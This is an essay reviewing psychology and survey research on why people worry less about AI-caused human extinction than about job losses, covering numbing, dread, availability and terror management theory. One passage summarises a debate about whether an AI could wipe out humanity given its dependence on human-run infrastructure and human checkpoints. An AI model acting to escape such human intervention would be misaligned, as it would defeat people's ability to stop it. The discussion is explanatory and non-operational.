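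*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) has the best data on how likely people think extinction is. Participants estimated the probability of extinction from any cause within the next 100 years or this century. The median American answered 5% in both July 2022 and March 2024, and the median Chinese participant answered 15% in February 2023. About three-quarters of each group gave at least 1%. Coleman and colleagues also cite a survey of 80 experts on extinction risk whose median answer was 6%, so the public is not obviously more complacent than the experts.

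These percentages may be unreliable. People who have never thought about the question may write down 5% to mean "small", and Coleman and colleagues warn that the answers could depend heavily on wording. In an earlier study they mention, only 3.1% of participants expected extinction within 100 years. The two results are compatible, because someone can expect humanity to last for thousands of years and still see a 5% chance that it won't survive this century.

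The 5% covers extinction from all causes, so the risk from AI must be smaller. A person who attributed a fifth of the total to AI would put the chance of extinction from AI at 1%. That is far below the likelihood of job loss, but not so low that likelihood alone settles how much to worry. The answer also depends on how bad people think extinction would be.

### How bad people think it is

A surprisingly large minority of people don't call extinction bad. In two American surveys by Coleman and colleagues, 69% and 66% of participants said that extinction within the next 100 years would be bad, about a quarter said it would be neither good nor bad, and nearly 7% said it would be good. Most participants pictured a catastrophe with great suffering, so the neutral answers don't seem to come from people imagining a painless end. People who sincerely hold these neutral or positive views have little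 reason to worry about extinction, however likely it is. That could explain low concern in up to a third of the public, but not in the rest.

People may instead think extinction is bad, but no worse in kind than other disasters. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He assumed that peace is best and extinction worst, and asked where the bigger difference lies. He predicted that most people would say it lies between peace and the war that kills 99%. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was bigger, because survivors could rebuild, whereas extinction would also destroy humanity's entire future.

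Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested the prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They replaced "peace", which has pleasant associations, with "no catastrophe", and lowered the death toll in the middle outcome to 80% to make recovery more believable. With today's eight billion people, that outcome would kill 6.4 billion, and extinction would kill 1.6 billion more. So for a person who counts only the immediate deaths, the difference between no catastrophe and 80% dying is four times as large as the difference between 80% and everyone dying.

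Most participants judged that difference to be larger, as Parfit had expected. Schubert and colleagues then gave other groups altered versions of the question. The table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad, meaning they judged the difference between 80% and 100% to be larger. It includes only participants who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst.

| Version of the question | British public | American public | Oxford students |
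|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | Not asked |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | Not asked |
| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | Not asked |
| Humanity, if it survives, has a very long and far better future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

All the altered versions raised the share significantly except the sterility version among Americans, where the rise could be due to chance. The first two, which were meant to weaken people's feeling for the victims, roughly doubled the British figure. Schubert and colleagues concluded that people concentrate on the immediate deaths and overlook the lost future. They also asked 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Of those who ranked the outcomes in the usual order, 86% found extinction uniquely bad on the plain version.

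In a blog post with the same title, Schubert (2019) describes the public's view as "relatively unstable". That is fair, since a few added sentences doubled the minority who agreed with Parfit. But those sentences came close to stating his argument, and half of the Britons and about six in ten of the Americans who read them still disagreed. Some of these people had presumably thought about the future and decided, as many philosophers have, that people who would never be born count for less than people who would die.

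This does little to explain why people worry less about extinction than about job losses. Schubert and colleagues compared extinction with the death of most of humanity, not with unemployment. Someone who gives no weight to future generations should still think eight billion deaths are worse than mass layoffs. A person who sees nothing uniquely bad about extinction might worry just as much about an engineered pandemic that leaves survivors, but has no reason to worry more about the labour market.

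People also say that extinction matters when asked about it on its own. In one of Schubert and colleagues' surveys, Americans tended to rate work on reducing extinction risk as more important to fund than education, health care or social security. In a survey by Coleman and colleagues, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be "the very highest priority" of governments and society. Yet when Coleman and colleagues asked other Americans to rank eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Only transport and car crashes ranked lower.

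### Why eight billion deaths may not feel worse

People may know that extinction would be terrible without feeling its scale, which would be a case of scope insensitivity. The psychologist Paul Slovic calls the loss of feeling behind it "psychic numbing". In *If I look at the mass I will never act*, Slovic (2007) tries to explain why decent people ignore genocide. He argues that feelings depend on images and attention, so people respond more to a single victim with a face than to a statistic.

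Numbing could take two forms. In the milder one, each further death still adds to people's distress, but less than the one before. In the more severe one, compassion peaks at a single victim and then declines until a large number of victims produces almost no feeling. Slovic thinks the decline may begin with the second victim, citing an experiment in which Swedish students gave less to two starving children together than to either child alone.

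A power function describes the milder form. If $N$ is the number of deaths, the felt size of the loss is

$$\psi = k N^{\beta},$$

where $k$ is a constant and $\beta$ measures sensitivity to scale. With $\beta = 1$, ten times as many deaths feel ten times as bad. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, cite a study of how people judge the death tolls of wars that found a $\beta$ of 0.32, at which ten times as many deaths feel only about twice as bad. But $\beta$ rose to 0.99 when the researchers gave the same tolls as deaths per day instead of deaths per war. Numbing of this kind is evidently not a fixed limit on what people can take in.

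Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked 54 students to imagine they were officials of a small country choosing which programmes to fund. Two programmes would each supply enough clean water to save 4,500 Rwandan refugees from cholera, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students compared each with programmes for roads and jobs at home. On a scale from −6 to +6, where positive numbers favoured the refugees, the programme for the small camp averaged +0.45 and the one for the large camp −0.20. When the researchers asked directly, 44% said it was better to save the lives in the smaller camp, although nearly all the students understood that the number saved was the same.

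That experiment has not replicated. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization*, repeated it three times, and each time people preferred to save lives in the larger camp. They also twice repeated a second experiment by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues, in which participants rated each refugee camp by itself, and found numbing both times. The five attempts had 4,799 participants in total. Numbing therefore seems to be real, but it depends on how people make the comparison, and researchers can't yet predict well when it will appear.

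These experiments are also hard to apply to extinction. They show that people care more about the proportion of lives saved than the number, and preventing extinction would save 100% of the people at risk. If people judged by proportion, they should find preventing extinction unusually attractive.

This research also shows that the number of people affected matters more when people see the options together. In experiments that Slovic describes, donors gave more towards treating one sick child than towards treating a group of eight. But when they had to choose between helping one of the eight and helping the other seven, 69% chose the seven. Most polls have people rate job losses and extinction in separate questions, where numbing should be strongest. If numbing is why people rate extinction low, extinction should rank higher when they choose directly between the two harms, but pollsters have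 not yet asked them to.

### A worked example

Suppose Daniel, a translator, thinks he has a 20% chance of losing his job to AI in the next 20 years. He puts the chance that AI kills everyone in that time at 1%. If he ranks the two risks by likelihood alone, losing his job comes first by 20 to 1.

Now suppose that he considers only his own interests, but takes into account how bad each outcome would be for him. Let $J$ be how bad it would be to lose his job and $D$ how bad it would be to die. His job comes first only if

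$$0.20 \times J > 0.01 \times D,$$

which means that his death must be less than 20 times as bad for him as losing his job. Daniel can check whether he believes that. If he were otherwise certain to be laid off, would he accept a 5% chance of dying to keep his job? At exactly 20 times as bad, he wouldn't mind either way. Most people would surely refuse, and in that case extinction comes first even on selfish grounds. He might still put his job first if he cares much less about things that would happen 15 years from now than about next year.

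By expected deaths, the comparison is hopelessly one-sided:

$$0.01 \times 8{,}000{,}000{,}000 = 80{,}000{,}000.$$

If Daniel lost his job, probably nobody would die. It may be fairer to compare extinction with job losses everywhere, so suppose there is a 20% chance that AI puts a billion people out of work and that one in a thousand of them dies as a result. That makes 200,000 expected deaths, and the expected deaths from extinction are 400 times as many. Daniel would have to lower his estimate of the chance of extinction from 1 in 100 to 1 in 40,000 for the expected deaths to be equal.

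At least in its milder form, numbing doesn't reverse this result either. With a $\beta$ of 0.32, eight billion deaths feel about 1,500 times as bad as one. A 1% chance of that should feel about 15 times as bad as one death, and Daniel's own family would be among the dead. If he still worries more about his job, his feelings have collapsed in the way Slovic fears, or he doesn't really believe the 1%, or his worry has little to do with this kind of arithmetic.

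Coleman and colleagues have some evidence for the last of these. They asked Americans how likely extinction would have to be this century to become society's top priority, and the median answer was 30%, six times the median estimate of how likely it was. In an experiment with 1,000 people, they first asked half the participants the same question about a risk to a city of one million. Thinking about the city lowered the median answer for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, presumably because people noticed how much more was at stake. But it didn't significantly change how they would divide resources between extinction and issues such as health care and education.

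In another experiment, Coleman and colleagues spent 10 to 15 minutes teaching people to multiply an event's probability by the size of its consequences, and told them to apply the method to extinction. This did not change their priorities either. The training lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%, which is not what one would expect if they had simply never thought to do the calculation. Coleman and colleagues suggest that priorities may be fairly fixed, whatever people believe about likelihood and severity. That would help explain why some voters in *The Argument*'s poll thought extinction likely but gave AI low priority.

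### Is the ranking a mistake?

Some AI researchers think the public is right to put extinction low on the list. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues wrote *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* in response to the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk should be a global priority. They accept that a superintelligent AI could in theory wipe out humanity, but call this "an extremely unlikely scenario". They argue that AI depends on people for its electricity, chips and data centres, so an AI that killed them would destroy its own support unless machines already ran everything from mining to chip-making. Reaching that point would take a long time, they argue, and people could notice the danger and intervene at each step.

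Richards and colleagues also think that prioritising extinction displaces other work, because governments can pass only so many laws. They ask whether work on extinction matters more at present than work on AI's effects on labour. They compare extinction from AI to an asteroid strike, which could also end humanity but which the world spends relatively little on. They would continue some research into both.

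Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, argues in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He uses commercial aviation as a rough guide. With about 100,000 flights a day and about three serious accidents a year, passengers accept a risk of around one in ten million per flight. Price treats that as an upper limit on the risk anyone should accept from a technology that might kill everyone. Daniel's 1% is 100,000 times higher than that limit.

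On this view, people who dismiss the danger need stronger evidence than people who warn of it, because a mistaken dismissal would do much more harm than a mistaken warning. Even if the checkpoints described by Richards and colleagues are sound, and they are 99.9% sure of it, the remaining 0.1% still amounts to eight million expected deaths. To satisfy Price, they would need to be far surer than that about a technology that doesn't exist yet.

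Richards and colleagues answer this type of argument by likening it to Pascal's wager, the claim that people should believe in God because the loss from being wrong would be infinite. An infinite loss outweighs everything else, however improbable, so the argument would justify almost any sacrifice. But the deaths of eight billion people would be a finite loss. In Daniel's case, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would mean 8,000 expected deaths, and he could reasonably decide that job losses mattered more.

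The objection is much stronger against people who also count future generations. Schubert and colleagues quote an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that humanity's future could hold at least $10^{16}$ lives. On that estimate, even a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction would mean an expected loss of ten million lives, more than almost any other problem could cause.

Price replies that the probabilities people put forward for AI are "very far from tiny". In one survey of AI researchers, half the respondents gave at least a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part, arguing that such questions promote the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence.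 Dietterich may be right that the figures are too high, but they would have to be thousands of times too high for expected deaths to justify the public's ranking.

The disagreement is mainly about how likely extinction is, and secondly about whether concern about it draws attention away from other harms. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that reading about catastrophe makes the public care less about immediate harms. But Richards and colleagues are mostly concerned with the time and money of legislators and research funders, whom Hoes and Gilardi didn't study.

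It also matters whether people like Daniel are ranking their own worries or the government's priorities. He can learn a new trade or save money in case he loses his job, but he can do almost nothing about extinction, so he has good reason to spend more time worrying about work. It would be much harder for him to defend wanting the government to rank them the same way if he believes the 1% figure. Many people seem to make roughly this distinction. When Coleman and colleagues asked who could meaningfully reduce the risk of extinction, Americans rated governments 5.8 out of 7 on average and ordinary citizens 3.0. In another of their surveys, the median participant guessed that the world spends 2% of its income on reducing the risk and thought it should spend 11%.

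## How do dread and familiarity shape the ranking?

If people don't set their worries by multiplying probability by severity, other qualities of a hazard must matter to them, and psychologists who study risk have long pointed to dread and familiarity. Dread is the degree to which a hazard seems uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal. Familiarity is the degree to which people know the hazard, can observe it and have experienced it. Based on dread, people should worry far more about extinction from AI than about job loss. But in some recent data people rate familiar hazards as riskier than unfamiliar ones, and job loss is much more familiar than extinction.

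### How psychologists measured dread

*How safe is safe enough?* (Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1978) examined why people accept some dangerous activities and object to safer ones. The researchers asked 76 people recruited through the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, about 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power.

Some participants ranked the 30 hazards by the risk of dying from them. They gave the safest a 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so a hazard ten times as risky got 100. Others did the same for benefits. Everyone then judged whether each risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer the activity would have to be. The instructions said that an unacceptable risk calls for serious action such as legislation, so these answers are a rough measure of demand for regulation.

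Finally, participants rated every hazard from 1 to 7 on nine qualities:

- whether people take the risk voluntarily
- how soon death would follow
- how well the people exposed understand the risk
- how well science understands it
- how far a person can control it
- how new it is
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers
- whether people can think about it calmly or feel a gut-level dread
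- how likely an accident or illness is to be fatal

These qualities overlap. For example, hazards that people consider new also tend to be ones they think nobody understands well. Factor analysis reduces such overlapping ratings to a few underlying dimensions, called factors. The researchers average the ratings for each hazard, calculate how strongly each pair of qualities is correlated across the 30 hazards, and find the combination of qualities that accounts for the most variation, then the next. A quality's "loading" is its correlation with a factor, from −1 to 1.

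Two factors accounted for 80% of the variation in people's ratings of risks in a 1978 study. Being unknown to the people exposed had a loading of 0.88 on one factor, and being fatal had a loading of 0.91 on the other. The factors were less distinct than later accounts suggest, because gut-level dread loaded on both (0.67 and 0.60). Later studies separated them better, and Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) called them "dread risk" and "unknown risk", the second of which is roughly the opposite of familiarity.

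Slovic then mapped hazards on two axes, dread and unknown risk. Nuclear reactor accidents were high on both, bicycles were low on both, and nuclear war was extreme on dread but near the middle on unknown risk. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more they wanted strict regulation to reduce it, while its position on the unknown-risk axis mattered much less. In the 1978 results, too, the hazards people thought riskiest were the ones they most wanted made safer, and only dread and fatality, of the nine qualities, correlated with perceived risk.

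### Does the pattern hold up?

Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study in 2013 with 75 Americans they had recruited online. The order in which people ranked the hazards by risk had hardly changed in 35 years (the correlation was 0.83). These are some of the average ratings:

| Hazard | Dread (1 to 7) | Kills many at once (1 to 7) | Unknown to those exposed (1 to 7) | Perceived risk (lowest possible 10) |
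|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 5.28 | 5.97 | 3.59 | 64 |
| Commercial aviation | 4.49 | 6.00 | 2.63 | 34 |
| Handguns | 4.36 | 4.04 | 1.78 | 77 |
| Vaccinations | 2.57 | 2.56 | 4.27 | 20 |
| Food colouring | 2.06 | 2.56 | 5.04 | 17 |
| Bicycles | 1.61 | 2.33 | 2.22 | 20 |

Two factors again explained most of the variation. Dread explained 37% of it, up from 21%. The dread factor now also included risks that people can't control and don't choose, which describes AI extinction well.

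The result for familiarity is more surprising. Let $D$ be a hazard's score on the dread factor and $U$ its score for being unknown, where zero is the average of the 30 hazards. The equation that best fitted the answers was

$$\text{perceived risk} = 35.3 + 4.36\,D - 4.48\,U.$$

So dread raised perceived risk about as much as being unknown lowered it. A hazard that scores 3 on both factors has a perceived risk of 35, no riskier than average. An equally dreaded hazard that people know well, with a $U$ of −3, scores 62, close to nuclear power. People often hear the opposite about fear of the unknown. For example, Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception* tells journalists that the harder a risk is to understand, the more afraid people are likely to be.

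The exact coefficients deserve little weight, because only 33 people supplied the risk scores and none of the 30 hazards could end humanity. Familiarity may also be a proxy for likelihood. People dread handguns and airliners about equally, but they know handguns better and rate them more than twice as risky. Handguns kill far more Americans, which is why people know the danger and also a good reason to rate it higher. When Fox-Glassman and Weber analysed the nine qualities separately, newness raised perceived risk, even though being poorly understood lowered it.

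By 2013, the link between perceived risk and desire for regulation had also disappeared. The correlation between how risky people thought a hazard was and how much safer they wanted it to be was 0.66 to 0.75 in 1978, but only about 0.2 in the repeat, which could be due to chance. People rated handguns the riskiest hazard, yet on average called that level of risk acceptable. Fox-Glassman and Weber could not explain the change. The two samples differ a lot, so the change may have more to do with the League of Women Voters sample than with shifts in attitudes over the intervening decades.

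Studies of other hazards support dread more than the two-factor map. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings of 1,004 sources of risk, including AI. The main factor in these ratings resembled dread and correlated at 0.82 with perceived risk. No clean "unknown" factor emerged, and the second factor explained barely more than the third or fourth. The nine ratings together predicted 82% of the variation in perceived risk. Adding data on the words people associate with each hazard raised this to 91%, so the standard questions evidently miss some of those associations.

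*Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) examined American views of COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against them. Catastrophe, dread and fatality grouped together in all four cases, but control and voluntariness formed a third factor in two. *An integrative framework for mapping the psychological landscape of risk perception*, a study of 54 consumer products, found that worry and severity belonged to the same factor as the danger being precisely known to the people at risk. This fits the 2013 result that known dangers seemed riskier.

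### Where AI falls on the map

AI extinction should score very high on dread, because nobody would choose it, hardly anyone would have any control over it, and it would kill everyone. It should also score high on unknown risk, because it has never happened and experts disagree about whether it could. Losing a job is rarely fatal, usually affects a limited number of people at a time, and has happened for as long as paid work has existed. If dread mostly determines how much people worry, as Slovic argues, people should worry far more about extinction than about jobs, but YouGov's respondents worried more about jobs.

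Perhaps people dread AI extinction less than its description would suggest. The question about dread is whether people can think about a risk calmly. Someone who regards AI extinction as science fiction can easily do that, even while agreeing that it would be fatal, catastrophic and beyond anyone's control.

Researchers could settle this by having people rate extinction from AI on the nine scales, but they have mostly studied less powerful forms of AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviews 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and finds that hardly any of the empirical ones cover artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human-like abilities in every area.

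*Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues, 2025) is the closest match. It surveyed 300 Italian workers, about half of them in information technology. In April 2025 they rated seven digital hazards on nine scales much like the original ones. Carbone and colleagues report that the ratings fitted the two-factor model acceptably, but they did not publish the loadings. All averages below are on scales from 1 to 7.

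| Hazard | Riskiness | Dread | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of login details | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 |
| Identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 |
| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
| Phishing | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 |
| Sharing information on social media | 5.35 | 4.26 | 3.56 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Browsing the internet | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 |

Workers dreaded generative AI about as much as phishing or stolen login details but rated it much less risky. It was also by far the least familiar hazard. This pattern resembles the one from 2013, but unfamiliarity may not explain the lower risk rating. Among individual workers, those who dreaded generative AI more also thought it riskier (a correlation of 0.47), but how unfamiliar they found it was almost unrelated to how risky they thought it was (−0.05). They may have rated it less risky because it is useful, or because phishing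 emails reach them every week. Carbone and colleagues defined generative AI by products such as ChatGPT, so the workers were not rating an AI that escapes human control.

Control seems to matter when people judge AI. Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski surveyed 891 Germans about AI in medicine, lending and recruitment for *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020). An AI that recommended a therapy caused little alarm, but one that chose the treatment by itself caused more. If people feel more threatened when AI takes over one medical decision, they should feel far more threatened when it takes over everything.

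Knowing about AI differs from being familiar with a particular harm. Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain (2024) argue in *Are the robots taking over?* that a lack of education about AI is one of the main causes of worry about existential risk, and that media exaggeration adds to it. If so, people who know more about AI should worry less about extinction. But in the YouGov poll that MarketingProfs reported, people who said they knew a great deal about AI were more concerned than the rest. Self-reported knowledge is a poor measure of education, but the result counts against the idea that better information would make the worry go away.

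### What could override dread

The most obvious explanation is ease of recall. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, which they called the availability heuristic. In an experiment they published in 1973, people listened to lists of 39 names. Some lists had 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and others had the sexes reversed. Of the 99 people asked which sex appeared more often, 80 wrongly picked the one with the famous names.

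Job loss is familiar because newspapers report layoffs, most people know someone who has lost a job, and machines replaced weavers and telephone operators long before AI. Human extinction has never happened, so no one has a memory of it. *The Terminator* gives people many images of it, as it did for the truck driver Ron Theusch, but viewers know that the film is fiction.

News seems to change how people see hazards. Fox-Glassman and Weber ran their survey in August 2013, a month after an airliner crashed at San Francisco and a gunman killed several people in Florida. Ratings of handguns and private flying had moved about two points towards "kills many at once" since 1978. Fox-Glassman and Weber suspect that recent news contributed, but they could not test this.

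Hoes and Gilardi's experiments come closer to testing the ease-of-recall explanation for AI, because people read headlines about catastrophe just before answering questions about it. The headlines only slightly raised their ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm. This is weaker evidence against the explanation than it looks, because the headlines warned that a catastrophe might happen rather than reporting one that had.

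Another explanation is psychological distance. Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed the idea, and argue that people think more abstractly about events that are far away in time or place, are unlikely, or happen to other people. Sucharita Chandran and Geeta Menon applied this to health warnings in 2004. They told some people how many fall victim to a disease "every day" and others how many fall victim "every year". People given the daily figure saw the danger as closer and more concrete, thought they were more at risk, and worried more.

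Most people see AI extinction as distant and unlikely, while layoffs are already happening. DIZH, a digital research initiative in Zurich, describes Hoes and Gilardi's results as showing that people are more concerned about immediate risks than about "speculative future scenarios", although Hoes and Gilardi didn't measure concern. Worry about jobs is also largely about the future. The Americans who told Pew that AI would mean fewer jobs were making a prediction about the next 20 years.

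Or people may care more about harms that involve themselves. The evidence usually cited is the self-reference effect, a finding about memory. In 1977 Timothy Rogers, Nicholas Kuiper and William Kirker showed students a series of adjectives and asked a question about each, such as whether it rhymed with another word, meant the same as another word, or described them. In a surprise test afterwards, the students recalled more of the words they had compared with themselves. People can easily connect job loss with their own rent and boss, while "the end of the human race" doesn't refer to them specifically. Still, an effect on memory for words may not extend to worry about harms, and extinction would involve the respondent too.

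The last candidate is that people judge risks by how they feel at the moment. George Loewenstein and colleagues, including Elke Weber of the 2013 survey, made this case in *Risk as feelings* (2001). They argued that feelings respond to how vivid and how near an outcome is, and hardly at all to its probability. An experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee shows how far this can go. They asked people what they would pay to avoid a painful electric shock or the loss of $20:

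| Chance of the bad outcome | Median price to avoid the shock | Median price to avoid losing $20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $7 | $1 |
| 99% | $10 | $18 |

For money, people paid something close to the expected loss. For the shock, a 99-fold rise in probability added only $3 to the price.

This ought to make extinction more worrying. If the thought of extinction felt like the thought of the shock, Ruth's 2% chance of extinction would trouble her nearly as much as her 80% chance of job losses. Loewenstein and colleagues' theory can explain a low ranking only if the thought of extinction arouses little feeling. That could be because people have nothing vivid to picture, because numbers in the billions leave them numb, or because they push the thought away before they feel anything.

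Likelihood may matter little to how people evaluate AI. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), 1,100 Germans rated 71 statements about what AI might do in future. How good or bad they thought each one was depended on its perceived benefits and risks, not on how likely they thought it was. The related *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) found that academic AI experts saw less risk than the public and gave risk less weight in their overall evaluation.

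### Nuclear war and people's own jobs

YouGov found more Americans concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity than about AI doing so, although hardly anyone alive has experienced a nuclear attack. So people can worry about a hazard they haven't experienced, but being able to picture it seems to make worry more likely. They have seen photographs of Hiroshima and film of mushroom clouds, they know that the weapons exist, and they hear governments threaten to use them. That fits both ease of recall and Slovic's map, on which nuclear war was far more familiar than its rarity would suggest.

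But Hiroshima is also evidence that nuclear weapons work and that a government will use them, so even a person who cared only about likelihood would worry more about nuclear war than about AI.

Asteroids are a better test of the two explanations. In YouGov's August 2025 poll, more Americans picked an asteroid than AI as one of the likeliest causes of human extinction. An impact like the one that wiped out the dinosaurs happens roughly once in a hundred million years, so the chance in any given century is about one in a million. Very few people who have thought about AI would put its risk that low, but even children know about the dinosaurs. Some respondents may have been thinking of the very distant future, in which case an asteroid is a sensible answer. Otherwise, the familiar precedent seems to have influenced them more than the probability.

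Several of these explanations fit less well when people are asked about their own jobs. A person's own job is closer to them than the national labour market and involves them more directly, so psychological distance and self-reference both predict that people will worry most about their own jobs, then about jobs in general, and least about extinction. But in YouGov's April 2026 poll, the order was jobs in general (76%), extinction (45%) and people's own jobs (36%).

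Ease of recall is a better explanation, because people read about layoffs that happened to others, while their own experience is mostly of still being employed. They may also be too optimistic about themselves. Carbone and colleagues asked the Italian workers they surveyed to rate their risk from cyber threats compared with people of the same age and skill, from −2 (much less) to 2 (much more). The average was −0.56 outside the IT sector and −1.12 within it. Most people can't be safer than their peers, so these averages show a bias, which was larger among the IT workers even though they had more expertise.

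The gap could exist without optimism, though. If AI eliminated one job in five, four workers in five would be right to expect both that there would be fewer jobs and that they would keep their own.

Dread and familiarity together can produce YouGov's order. Job losses across the economy are familiar, and people may dread them much more than losing their own job because they would hit millions of people who have no control over them. That would put them first. Extinction is more dreadful but much less familiar, which would put it in the middle. Losing one's own job is familiar but the least dreadful of the three, so it comes last. However, this explanation was easy to construct after seeing the answers, because with two factors and no measured scores, almost any order of three harms could be made to fit. To test it, researchers would need to have people rate all three harms on Fischhoff's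 nine scales and see whether the scores predict how much each person worries.

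## What does terror management theory say about thoughts of death?

Terror management theory holds that people control their fear of death by defending their worldview and self-esteem. This could explain why people who accept that a danger is real still don't dwell on it. But the theory supports two conflicting predictions about human extinction. People might push the thought away, as they do with their own death, or they might find it more alarming than their own death, because nothing they care about would outlive them. The few experiments on extinction itself give more evidence of disbelief than of alarm.

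### From Becker to a theory

Terror management theory is based on the work of Ernest Becker, an American cultural anthropologist. In *The Denial of Death* (1973), Becker argued that people do most of what they do to ignore or escape the fact that they will die. He thought this knowledge would fill them with terror if their cultures had not developed ways to control it.

American psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon turned Becker's argument into terror management theory in 1986. A reviewer for *American Psychologist* thought it would interest no psychologist, living or dead, and an editor told them they needed evidence. The Ernest Becker Foundation's *Terror Management Theory* now puts the number of studies on the theory at more than 1,500.

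According to the theory, people protect themselves from the terror with a cultural worldview and with self-esteem. A worldview is a picture of reality that gives life meaning and sets standards for living well. Self-esteem is the belief that one is meeting those standards. People need both because, under their worldview, only those who meet its standards can expect to be safe. Those people can expect a just world, in which bad things don't happen to good people, and some form of immortality.

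Literal immortality is life after death, as in heaven or reincarnation. Symbolic immortality is living on through something that outlasts the body, such as a family, a nation or other people's memories. *Thinking about Death Reduces Delay Discounting* describes five ways people seek symbolic immortality, including having children. Suppose Daniel, the translator from the earlier example, doesn't believe in an afterlife but has a daughter and has translated a dozen novels. According to the theory, he can bear the thought of dying partly because he expects his daughter and his translations to survive him.

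Four hypotheses follow, which Pyszczynski, Lockett and colleagues (2021), in *Terror Management Theory and the COVID-19 Pandemic*, set out with close relationships as a third source of protection:

- Reminders of death make people more committed to their worldview, self-esteem and relationships, and more inclined to defend them.
- Strengthening any of the three makes people less anxious when something threatens them.
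- Threats to any of the three make death-related thoughts more accessible.
- Defending any of the three after a reminder of death makes those thoughts less accessible again.

Researchers usually measure death-thought accessibility by having people complete word fragments. For example, someone who sees COFF followed by two blanks can write COFFEE or COFFIN, and people with death on their minds should write COFFIN more often.

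The hypothesis about threats also applies to work. Pyszczynski and colleagues argue that people who lost their jobs in the pandemic also lost an important source of self-esteem, and with it some of their protection against the fear of death. If that is right, the prospect of unemployment should make thoughts of death more accessible. Fear of death could then increase worry about jobs as well as reduce worry about extinction.

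### How the experiments work

Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2018) followed the standard procedure closely in *The Impact of Mortality Salience on Intergenerational Altruism*. They recruited Americans online in August 2016 and told them the study had several unrelated parts. One group answered the two questions that make up the usual mortality salience treatment. The first was "Briefly describe the emotions that the thought of your own death arouses in you". The second asked them to write, as specifically as they could, what would happen to them as they died and once they were dead.

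Another group answered the same two questions about a visit to the dentist. Dental pain is the usual control topic because it is unpleasant but not deadly. If people respond to thoughts of the dentist just as they do to thoughts of death, a bad mood is probably the cause. A third group wrote about shopping for groceries. On a scale from 1 to 5, negative feelings averaged 1.72 after writing about death, 1.78 after the dentist and 1.39 after shopping, so writing about the dentist was about as unpleasant as writing about death.

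Everyone then spent about a minute on a word-search puzzle to take their minds off what they had written. After the puzzle, Hu and colleagues measured how people weighed the needs of future generations and how important they considered various social and environmental goals.

About a quarter of the 398 recruits dropped out, mostly at or before the writing task. The dropout rate was similar in the death group (24%), the dentist group (25%) and the shopping group (23%). If people tried hard to avoid thinking about death, more of those asked to write about it should have left.

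The best-known experiment, which is older and simpler, appears in *Evidence For Terror Management Theory* (Rosenblatt, Greenberg and colleagues, 1989). The researchers gave packets of forms to municipal judges in a large southwestern US city, and 22 returned them. Each judge read a brief about a woman charged with prostitution and set her bond, the sum a defendant must put up to be released before trial. Half of the packets also contained the two questions about death, disguised as a new personality test.

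Judges who had written about their own death set an average bond of $455, compared with $50 for the others. The difference was barely statistically significant. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about $15 to $795, so the experiment gives some evidence that the reminder raised the bond but leaves the size of the effect very uncertain. The comparison was also weak because the other judges answered no extra questions, such as questions about the dentist. Rosenblatt and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in anxiety, depression or hostility.

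They explain the higher bond as a defence of the judges' worldview, since punishing someone who breaks a moral rule affirms the rule. In that case, a reminder of death should make people harsher only if they disapprove of prostitution. Rosenblatt and colleagues tested this on students, comparing the third with the most favourable attitudes to prostitution and the third with the least favourable. These are the average bonds they set:

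| View of prostitution | Reminded of death | Not reminded |
|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable | $414 | $78 |
| Favourable | $146 | $118 |

This is better evidence for the theory than the judges' results, because a bad mood might make anyone harsher but wouldn't obviously affect only those who disapproved. The students who had written about death also rated the experimenter no worse than the other students did.

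*Evidence for Terror Management Theory II* (Greenberg, Solomon and colleagues, 1990) reported a similar effect on how 46 Christian students rated two strangers, one Christian and one Jewish. Without a reminder of death, the students liked the two about equally (28 and 29 points). After a reminder, they gave the Christian 30 points and the Jewish stranger 26. Some later attempts to reproduce effects of this kind have failed, including those in *Not so terrifying after all*.

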